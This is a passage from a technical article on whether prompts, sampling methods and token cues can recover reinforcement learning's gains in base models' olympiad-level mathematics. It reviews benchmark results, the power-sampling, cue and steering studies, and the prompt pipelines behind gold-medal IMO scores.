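| IMO-AnswerBench | 8 | 88.7% | 84.5% | 64.5% |

IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad-level problems with short answers. So within eight tries, the best of these base models gets the right final answer to nearly nine in ten problems roughly like those at the IMO. These results don't involve proofs, and some of the 2026 exam questions may have been in the training text. Still, the figures are evidence that base models have some ability at this level of mathematics without RL.

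The training text is part of the explanation. Yandex's model finished its training with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. NVIDIA mixed reasoning datasets into pretraining, and RL-trained models generated some of the other synthetic data. These are therefore base models only in the narrow sense.

Scores also depend heavily on how a laboratory runs the test. NVIDIA's model scored 53 per cent on one year's AIME when NVIDIA tested it and 90 per cent on another year's when Yandex did, a gap too wide for the exams alone to explain. The gap was wider still for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a 284-billion-weight model, which scored close to zero on these hard exams in every setting Yandex tried but 80.7 per cent on the easier MATH500 when its prompt included worked examples. A low score from a bare prompt can therefore hide considerable mathematical skill, although the problems also differed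 in this case.

### Choosing likelier responses without a judge

In practice, someone has to choose one response from the many. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the base model's own probabilities to do it, leaving both the weights and the prompt unchanged. If p(x) is the probability of a whole response x, their method aims to draw responses with probability proportional to

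p(x)^α, with α greater than 1.

This is the power distribution. At α = 4, the value they used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling, an older and simpler method, gives a different result because it applies the power to each next token separately. In a variant of Karan and Du's example, responses have two tokens, and *ab* has probability 0.4, *ba* and *bb* 0.3 each, and *aa* zero. Low-temperature sampling raises the total probability of each first token to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.6⁴ for *b*, so it starts with *b* 84 per cent of the time. The power distribution raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for *b*. It starts with *a* 61 per cent of the time, because *a* leads to the most likely response. In a proof, *b* is like an opening with many mediocre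 continuations, and *a* is like one with a single good continuation.

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain, a process that repeatedly makes a random change to its current state:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, up to the end of the block.
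3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)^α q(x | x′) / (p(x)^α q(x′ | x))), where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After ten such proposals, add the next block and repeat, until the response ends.

The q terms correct for the fact that likely texts are proposed more often. If the proposals came from p itself, the fraction would reduce to (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1). The chain would then always accept a more likely text, and would accept a text half as likely as the current one one time in eight. Given enough steps, the chain samples from the power distribution.

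On MATH500, power sampling raised a 7-billion-weight mathematical Qwen model from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, against 78.5 after RL. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0, which accounts for most of that gain. On a programming benchmark outside the RL run's training domain, power sampling beat RL by 57.3 to 53.7. It used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for responses that averaged 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings a 10,000-token proof would take about 130 times as many tokens as a single ordinary attempt. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version without the Markov chain that scored slightly higher, at 75.8 per cent. Drawing 32 complete responses and keeping the most likely one scored only 68.4.

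Power sampling has not worked on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with two Qwen3 base models. It beat ordinary sampling in only one of four comparisons, where it tied with always choosing the most likely next token. Their RL-trained models scored 6 to 14 points higher. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12 to 22 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 7 to 13 per cent.

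Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) suggest why in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. With practical amounts of compute, these samplers don't get close to the power distribution, and in effect just keep the most likely text they have found. A much simpler procedure, which writes several responses in parallel and periodically copies the most likely ones over the rest, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the power distribution more faithfully, the improvement over low-temperature sampling was inconsistent. Choosing by likelihood helps when the correct solution is already among the texts to which the model assigns the highest probability, but on a hard problem the most likely text may well be fluent and wrong.

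### How many samples would a gold medal take?

In an online discussion in late 2025, one participant cited Yue and colleagues' results as a sign that base models reason better than RL-trained ones if they get enough tries. Another doubted that this would hold for heavier RL, and asked whether a base model could win IMO gold with any number of samples. The first replied that this was vacuously true, and that the real question was how many samples it would take.

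In principle, a base model sampled often enough will produce olympiad solutions, because it gives every token some probability at every step. Every finite text therefore has a positive probability, including six perfect proofs. This is also true of random typing, which, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would produce a given 2,000-token proof on average once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries. Under common sampling settings, the claim can even be false. Yue and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 95 per cent of the total probability, so a proof that depends on a token outside that set can never appear.

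Nobody has measured how often a base model writes a correct proof of a new IMO problem, so the table takes a range of possible rates and shows what each would require for a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct proof of a single problem. It assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt and, for the last column, a human marker who spends ten minutes per attempt and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Success rate per try | Tries needed | Tokens | Time to mark them all |
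|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 30 million | 3 months |
| One in a million | 3 million | 30 billion | 250 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 30 trillion | 250,000 years |

If one response in a thousand is correct, sampling is practical. At one in a million, a single problem would need 3 million responses. DeepSeek-R1's whole RL run used about 5 million, and it also improved the model on later problems. At one in a billion, a single problem would take more tokens than the 25 trillion NVIDIA used to pretrain the model in *Nemotron 3 Super*. A prompt that raised the rate a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, would still leave the model useless in an exam.

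Finding a correct response among the samples is harder than generating one. Majority voting misses many correct answers even when the answers are short. With 16 responses per problem, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave at least one correct answer on 30 per cent of the AIME problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 17 per cent. Voting can't select a correct response that appears only once in a million tries.

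Suppose a base model writes a correct proof once in a million tries, and an automatic checker accepts every correct proof. For even half of the accepted proofs to be correct, the checker could accept only about one wrong proof in a million. Accepting one in a thousand would be very good for a checker of ordinary written mathematics, but over 3 million tries it would let through about 3,000 wrong proofs along with about three correct ones. The model could avoid this problem by writing in a formal language that a program can check mechanically, but it would then have to produce correct formal proofs often enough, which is a different skill.

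The same online discussion proposed a direct test: sample both DeepSeekMath-V2, a then newly released model that reaches gold-medal level, and its base model, and compare the results. Anyone with enough computing power could do this because the weights are public, but no such comparison appears to have been published. It would require many responses from the base model and a grader able to read them, though even a few thousand attempts per problem would show whether the first row of the table is realistic.

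## How much of reinforcement learning's gain can a few words recover?

If RL mostly makes a base model more likely to write solutions that it already wrote occasionally, a well-chosen opening to the response might have the same effect. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by starting the model's responses with one or two fixed tokens. On fairly easy contest problems, the tokens recovered all the accuracy that RL had added. On hard problems, they recovered all of it for one model but only about half for another.

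### Choosing a cue without an answer key

The idea came from a pattern in the output of Olmo-3-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. On MATH-500, half of its correct responses began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14 per cent of its incorrect ones. The model added the full stop because the prompt's last sentence lacked one. On the 340 problems where only some responses opened this way, those responses were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others.

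This is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues fixed the opening themselves and let the model continue. They chose the opening in four steps:

1. A beam search extended the most probable openings one token at a time, keeping the best 40 at each step and stopping at two tokens. The 20 with the highest average probability over 100 training problems became the candidates.
2. For each candidate, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 30 training problems.
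3. A program measured how far the 16 final answers agreed, using the entropy H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a. H is 0 bits if all 16 agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if all 16 differ.
4. The candidate with the lowest average entropy won, provided that it didn't leave many more responses without an answer.

None of these steps uses the correct answers. The method relies on right answers agreeing while wrong ones vary. For Olmo, it picked a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", which lowered the entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. Wang and colleagues then scored 500 two-token openings against the correct answers, and the best beat this cue by only 1.1 points. For Qwen3-14B, a larger base model, the method picked "Alright" and a comma.

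Agreement among answers is a poor guide to correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. Like majority voting, it also needs short answers to compare, so it wouldn't work for olympiad proofs.

### Two tokens against an RL run

Each model used the same cue for every problem. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct. AMC 23 comes from the contest that American students take before the AIME, and OlympiadBench here means 300 text-only competition problems.

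| Exam | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |

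The prompts already told both models to work "step by step", so these gains come on top of that instruction.

Qwen did about as well with the cue as with RL on every exam. For Olmo, the cue recovered all of RL's gain on MATH-500 but less on the harder exams: 81 per cent on AMC 23, 70 per cent on OlympiadBench, and 49 and 60 per cent on the two AIME exams.

The two models' RL versions were trained differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Olmo's developers trained and released its RL version, while Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen version themselves, for 300 steps on the MATH training problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. That comes to about 154,000 responses, compared with roughly five million for DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen developers' finished model, which went through several further stages of training, scores 96.8 per cent on MATH-500. The cue closes a little under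 60 per cent of the gap between the base model's score and that one.

With 16 tries per problem, Olmo solved 52 per cent of the 2024 AIME without the cue and 57 per cent with it, a difference within the sampling error. The cue mostly helped Olmo produce solutions it could already find more frequently, much as small RL runs do. Qwen's 16-try score rose from 38 to 62 per cent with the cue, so with the plain prompt it rarely or never solved many problems that were within its ability.

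Cued responses are also longer. Olmo's averaged 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, and extra working could by itself improve accuracy. But Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the cued ones and still scored lower than responses with no cue. They also cut every response off at the same length and counted only answers that appeared before the cut. Cued responses were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Without the cue, majority voting needed nine responses from Olmo, and 18 from Qwen, to match the accuracy of a single cued response on MATH-500.

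### What RL had changed

Wang and colleagues gave the base and RL versions the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position to find where RL had changed the models. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. RL had raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65, and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58.

On MATH-500, nearly all of Olmo's gain from RL came from how the response began. In a swap experiment, one version of the model wrote everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens, and the other version wrote the rest. The base model scored 77.7 per cent when it continued from the RL version's opening, slightly better than the 75.1 the RL version scored alone. The RL version scored 43.7 when it continued from the base model's opening, barely above the 41.7 the base model scored alone.

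Wang and colleagues got most of the gain without rewards or a cue in the prompt. They edited one weight matrix in the last layer so that the model produced the cue itself 95 per cent of the time, and its accuracy came close to that of the model prompted with the cue.

The learned opening can also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. An RL version of the 32-billion-weight Olmo scored 89.7 per cent on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, but 54.3 with another reasonable prompt. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4. On the 2024 AIME, the second prompt with the cue reached 55.2 per cent, against 41.8 for the training prompt, so RL had left this model well short of what it could score with a better prompt.

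### Why "Okay" works

The word "Okay" contains no mathematical explanation, but it opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training text, and many of those traces came from RL-trained models. Wang and colleagues tested whether this association causes the effect by editing the text and retraining the model. Each run started from the same checkpoint and used 10 billion tokens of mid-training text, with the documents in the same order. The scores are percentages on MATH-500.

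| Mid-training text | No cue | "Okay" as cue | "Chicken" as cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Chicken" replaces "okay" everywhere | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, and "Okay" also replaces the label "Question:" in short quizzes | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

When a model trained on the original text had to begin its response with "Chicken", it went on to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still described a chicken as a bird in other contexts. After the second edit, the model treated "Okay" as a sign that a new quiz question was coming, so it wrote one and left the actual problem unsolved. In a full-length training run of 100 billion tokens, the first edit raised accuracy with the "Chicken" cue from 18 to 77 per cent.

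The same thing happened with an instruction. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text raised the score for the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4 to 16.5 per cent. "Think step by step" scored 14.9 per cent in the same model.

Mid-training does not fully explain the effect. "Okay" kept its effect after Wang and colleagues removed it from the mid-training text. It also helped somewhat at the end of pretraining, presumably because people write it before thinking aloud. "Hmm" opens only 13 of nearly 149,000 traces but worked about as well as "Okay".

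These experiments give the mixture argument for prompting some direct support, because the researchers could change what kind of text a word was evidence for. They also show that the cue replaces only the RL run on Olmo itself, since Olmo learned, partly from RL-trained models, the way of working that the cue selects.

### How much depends on the reasoning traces

Yandex's report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* shows how much such text can change a base model. Yandex tested its model before and after the final training stage, which included reasoning and agent data. All figures are percentages.

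| Exam | Tries | Before the stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 32 | 33.3 | 96.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 32 | 24.3 | 96.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 8 | 30.7 | 88.7 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 86.6 | 91.1 |

For part of this stage, Yandex's pipeline extracted about 980 million problems from web documents and kept roughly one million. It selected competition problems that ask for a computed result and sent those asking for a proof to separate branches. It then generated eight solutions to each problem and kept those with the most common answer, if at least half agreed on it. Leaving out solutions longer than 8,000 tokens substantially reduced performance. Selecting solutions with backtracking added little beyond selecting long ones, and selecting for self-checking added nothing.

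The gap in the table could mean that the reasoning stage taught the model a great deal of mathematics, or that the model already knew most of it but didn't write out long attempts until it had seen many examples. Yandex's next experiment supports the second explanation, though not decisively. Yandex gave both versions the same supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses). Afterwards, the version with the reasoning stage led by only 3.8 points on HMMT, measured with a single try. This gap is not strictly comparable with the one in the table because the number of tries differs, and the fine-tuning examples may themselves have taught some mathematics.

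A useful test would be to look for a prompt that improves the earlier version as much as the fine-tuning did. Outsiders can't run this test because Yandex released only the later version.

### Instructions, templates and worked examples

The best-known prompt of this kind, "Let's think step by step," predates reasoning models. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that it encourages a model to write out intermediate steps, and Jason Wei and colleagues used worked examples for the same purpose. The "duck duck goose" experiment suggests that the words' history in the training text matters at least as much as their meaning, which seemed the natural explanation in 2022.

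Even the text around a problem can determine whether a base model works at all. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models the same mathematics problems in different templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the problem. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, with one response per problem and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| What surrounds the problem | Correct |
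|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples before it | 61.6% |
| Qwen's own chat format, with an instruction to reason step by step | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template, which describes an assistant that thinks before answering | 0.0% |

A person using common sense would probably have ranked these in nearly the opposite order. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question its most familiar input. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to attempt an answer inside the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1's RL, was the least likely of all to answer a bare question.

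Template and cue also interact. With no cue, the 32-billion-weight Olmo scored 69.8 per cent on MATH-500 under one of Wang and colleagues' templates and 46.0 under another. With a cue, the first template scored 85.2 and the second 91.5. Someone who picked the best template first and then looked for a cue to go with it would have missed the best combination.

The drawback of worked examples is that the model copies their style as well as their method. Yandex found that MATH-500 scores generally rose when the examples contained longer reasoning, though the size of the effect varied between models. On harder problems, examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so Yandex used none for the AIME, HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench tests. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. With four fairly short worked examples, Qwen3-14B scored 52.3 per cent on MATH-500, about 20 points below its score with a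 plain instruction. Adding the cue after the examples raised its score to 83.0 per cent.

Worked examples in an olympiad prompt would therefore probably need to be long, with polished solutions as well as the false starts and checks that published solutions usually leave out.

### Models that no cue helped

Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from the cues. Under the plain prompt, it scored 0.5 per cent on MATH-500, and 94 per cent of its responses contained no answer that a program could extract. The best cue raised the score to 2.0 per cent. Four worked examples with no cue raised it to 18.7 per cent, so the model had some ability that the plain prompt did not bring out, but every cue that Wang and colleagues added to the examples lowered the score. They suggest that Llama may respond so little because of differences in the reasoning-related text these models trained on.

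With its cue, SmolLM3-3B, a smaller base model, improved from 19.3 to 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 but only from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent on the harder 2024 AIME. RL on MATH problems raised the AIME score to at most 3.5 per cent under the same prompt. A failure to find a good prompt seems unlikely to explain the low AIME score, since the same prompt more than doubled the MATH-500 score.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and in most cases the training data contained many reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues restrict their claim to RL applied directly to a base model, and note that multi-stage pipelines may add abilities that no cue can draw out. Their mathematics tests all required short answers, and the hardest was the AIME.

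### RL as a reweighting of the base model

There is a mathematical reason to think that RL's change might be small enough for a prompt to imitate. Write p for the base model and π for the trained one. As Liu and colleagues explain, a common objective for RL is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from p, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible π can be written down exactly. For a problem x and a response y with reward R(x, y), it is

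π*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

So the optimum is the base model with its probabilities reweighted. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the odds of a correct response go up by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The optimum then solves a problem 96 per cent of the time if the base model solves it once in a thousand tries, and 2 per cent of the time if the base model solves it once in a million. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with all its wrong responses deleted and the relative odds of the right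 ones unchanged.

An ideal prompt would have the same effect, and the change takes little information. Singling out a one-in-a-million event takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries nearly 17 bits.

The reward depends on each problem's answer key. The 20 bits that pick out a correct proof of one problem don't help with the next, so a fixed prompt can supply only information that is useful for all the problems.

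The trained model has no answer key in an exam either, so whatever it carries over from training to new problems must also be general, such as a habit of checking results or trying small cases. A prompt could plausibly supply the same habits, depending on how many RL instils. One page of text can state a few, while weights can hold thousands, each tied to a particular kind of expression or situation.

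The formula is also an idealisation. Liu and colleagues set β to zero, as is common when a program checks the answers. Any model that is always right is then optimal, so the formula no longer specifies a unique model. Real training takes many small steps, each based on responses from the current model, and the trained model can end up writing text very different from the base model's usual text.

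### Learning to reason in 26 bytes

One way to estimate how much RL adds is to limit how much it can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) let RL adjust only 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, the update takes 26 bytes.

Their method replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many matrices in the network can share these numbers, so a few numbers can alter every layer.

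On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model reached 91 per cent. The size of the gain is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another. The harder benchmarks are more informative.

| Exam | Before RL | 13 numbers trained | 196 numbers trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
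| AMC 23 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Training thirteen numbers with reinforcement learning captured about three-quarters of the gain on the AIME. Ordinary training on written solutions did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83 per cent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think this is because imitation forces a model to store every detail of the text, relevant or not, whereas a reward isolates what matters. One theory they offer for why so few numbers are enough is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps towards longer responses.

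The model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. Llama models again responded less and barely improved when RL could adjust fewer than five numbers. Adjusting a few numbers also recovered a smaller share of the gain where full training helped more. For a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, full training raised the AIME score from 13.3 to 40.0 per cent, while training 196 numbers raised it to 20.0, a quarter of the gain. Training 100,000 numbers raised it only to 30.0.

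### Steering a base model at chosen moments

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered the base model as it generated text, without changing its weights. They first sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories per model, such as checking a result or setting up a subgoal. For each category, they fitted a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activations.

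The base model then generated a solution while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the trained model's internal state to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model. This happened at about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens for models trained purely with RL.

On average, the steered base models recovered about 76 per cent of the gain from RL. When the trained model had instead learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, they recovered 11 per cent of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that weaknesses in how they fitted the vectors could also explain the low recovery for imitation.

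Control experiments support the claim that the choice of step matters. With randomly chosen categories, recovery fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Steering with random vectors made the models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions also made the smaller of the two models worse.

For the largest RL-trained model, with 32 billion weights, prompting recovered 94 per cent of the gain on GSM8K but 60 per cent on MATH500 and 49 per cent on another set of competition problems. The smallest model showed the opposite trend, though its gain from RL was much smaller. The tests limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is short for olympiad work.

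This is strong evidence that a base model can carry out many of the individual steps, but weaker evidence about prompting, because the RL-trained model was present throughout and decided when to intervene. A prompt that replaced it would have to get the base model to make those decisions itself.

### From a small change to a short prompt

Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, about as much information as 12 or 13 tokens carry. If 208 bits are enough to turn a weak reasoner into a good one, a one-sentence prompt might be enough too.

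There are about as many 13-token prompts as settings of the 13 numbers, but the two may not produce the same behaviours. The numbers act on every layer each time the model writes a token, and they can change how strongly the model attends to one word of the problem relative to another. Petrov and colleagues proved that a prefix can't change this relative attention within a single attention layer. A short prompt can have a large effect only if the model has already learned from its training text to respond to it that way.

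A second difference is that a prompt is complete before the solution begins, whereas trained weights can respond to whatever has happened by line 400. A prompt could ask the model to check its work regularly, but the model would still have to notice when a check is due. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult. When they inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's responses, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 38 per cent to about 70. Inserting it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 per cent.

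A small change can also be hard to find. Morris and colleagues needed about 90,000 graded responses to train their 13 numbers for GSM8K, even though the training algorithm could calculate which way to move each number. There is no such calculation for ordinary words. Token cues are easy to find because they are short enough for a researcher to test a few hundred likely ones. When Wang and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to look for longer openings, it found instructions of 9 and 64 tokens that scored lower than the two-token cues.

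The token cues show that a short prompt can reproduce a small change from reinforcement learning when the model already has a complete way of working through a problem and some phrase regularly came just before it in the training text. Recent base models meet both conditions for contest problems with short answers, but it is unclear whether they meet either for full olympiad proofs, since much of the reasoning text in their training ends in a number.

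In the main experiments, on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, the cues multiplied the odds of a correct response by two to five. But if a base model proves a new IMO problem once in a thousand tries, which may be generous, a prompt would have to multiply the odds by about 4,000 to reach the 80 per cent success rate that would make gold likely.

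## What has actually produced gold-medal scores, and how much of it was prompting?

Every system known to write gold-medal proofs combines a trained model with a lot of computation at exam time, and most also use carefully written prompts. It is hard to tell how much each part contributes, because few teams have published results with one part removed.

### The official results of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each earned 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, with complete proofs for the first five problems and none for the sixth. Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Test-time compute scaling means letting a model work longer on each problem, in this case for hours.

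Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that DeepMind trained Gemini with new RL techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and had it explore several solutions in parallel. DeepMind also gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added "general hints and tips" on IMO problems to its instructions. This is much like the handbook that strict prompting allows. But DeepMind published neither the hints nor a score without them, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped, if at all.

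In 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit.

Less is known about how these systems worked. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family. According to DataNorth AI's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), its developers built a scaffold that generated proofs recursively and used tools to check and improve them. They also promote a training method called TEMPO as an improvement on GRPO, the RL algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, but by mid-August they had not published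 the promised technical report. Huawei entered a system built specifically for contests. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, describes how the system turns problems into formal statements, backtracks when its reasoning fails, and uses outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. The article doesn't mention how Huawei trained the model.

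The perfect scores are therefore little help in judging what prompts can do. The most useful evidence comes from two academics who trained nothing.

### A gold-medal score from a loop of prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took models that anyone could pay to use and called them repeatedly with different prompts. One model plays every role:

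1. The model writes a first solution.
2. It reviews that solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a new prompt, it acts as a marker, checks the proof step by step and writes a "bug report" listing the faults.
4. Optionally, it goes through the report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the proof using the report, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes verification five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

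If an attempt fails, the whole procedure can start afresh, and several attempts can run in parallel.

The prompts contain almost no mathematics. The solver prompt opens with "Rigor is Paramount" and says that a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as a failure. It tells a model that can't finish not to guess, but to present whatever it can prove, such as a key lemma or one of several cases. The response must give a verdict on whether the solution is complete, then a sketch of the method, then a full proof with no commentary or failed attempts.

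The verifier prompt tells the model to "act as a verifier, NOT a solver" and not to repair anything. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a critical error, the model skips everything that depends on the faulty step but still checks any independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues checking, so one report can cover the whole proof.

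The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search or other tools. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7 per cent, although five full solutions out of six come to 83.3. Their evidence is the full proofs they published, not an official mark. All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where the tiles could lie.

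The first version of the work used hints on two problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Critics could fairly object that a person had chosen these methods after reading the problems. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still got both solutions from Gemini, though this took more computation (they don't say how much). The runs with Grok-4 and GPT-5 never used hints. These results suggest that the hints mainly reduced the amount of searching. Both methods are also standard enough that a program working through a list could have suggested them.

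### Was it the wording or the loop?

The comparison figures come from the project behind *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from newly released competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it rated best. Human graders then marked that solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent (about 13 of 42 points), Grok-4 21.4 per cent (about 9) and GPT-5 38.1 per cent (about 16), all below the bronze cutoff of 19 points.

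So generating 32 attempts and choosing one was far from enough. The solver prompt wasn't enough without the loop either. Huang and Yang read a random selection of first drafts and found the overall quality "pretty low". Those drafts are the closest the experiment came to strict prompting, and they came from some of the strongest models then available.

Some of the improvement came from giving the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and nearly always ran out while writing the first draft. The self-improvement step gave it up to 32,768 more, and Huang and Yang saw the solutions get noticeably better at this point, before any verifier had checked them.

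Nobody seems to have run the same loop with plainer prompts, which is the obvious way to measure how much the wording matters. Huang and Yang also don't report the total attempts or tokens behind each accepted proof, so their comparison with 32 samples isn't at equal compute. The same problem affects an otherwise impressive independent test by MathArena, which ran the published code with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7 per cent.

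Two later projects show more clearly what repeated checking and repair can add. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Huang and Yang loop to SU-01, a much smaller model they had trained themselves. SU-01's scores on the 2025 IMO are below.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
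| Direct answer | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| With the loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |

Of the 14 points the loop gained, 12 came from Problems 1 and 3, where the direct answers had earned almost nothing, so it did more than tidy up nearly finished proofs. The other two came from Problems 4 and 5. An automatic grader marked the direct answers and human experts marked the loop's answers, so small differences mean little. Huang and Yang's models may have needed less help on some problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved one medium-difficulty problem in the MathArena test and come fairly close on two easier ones.

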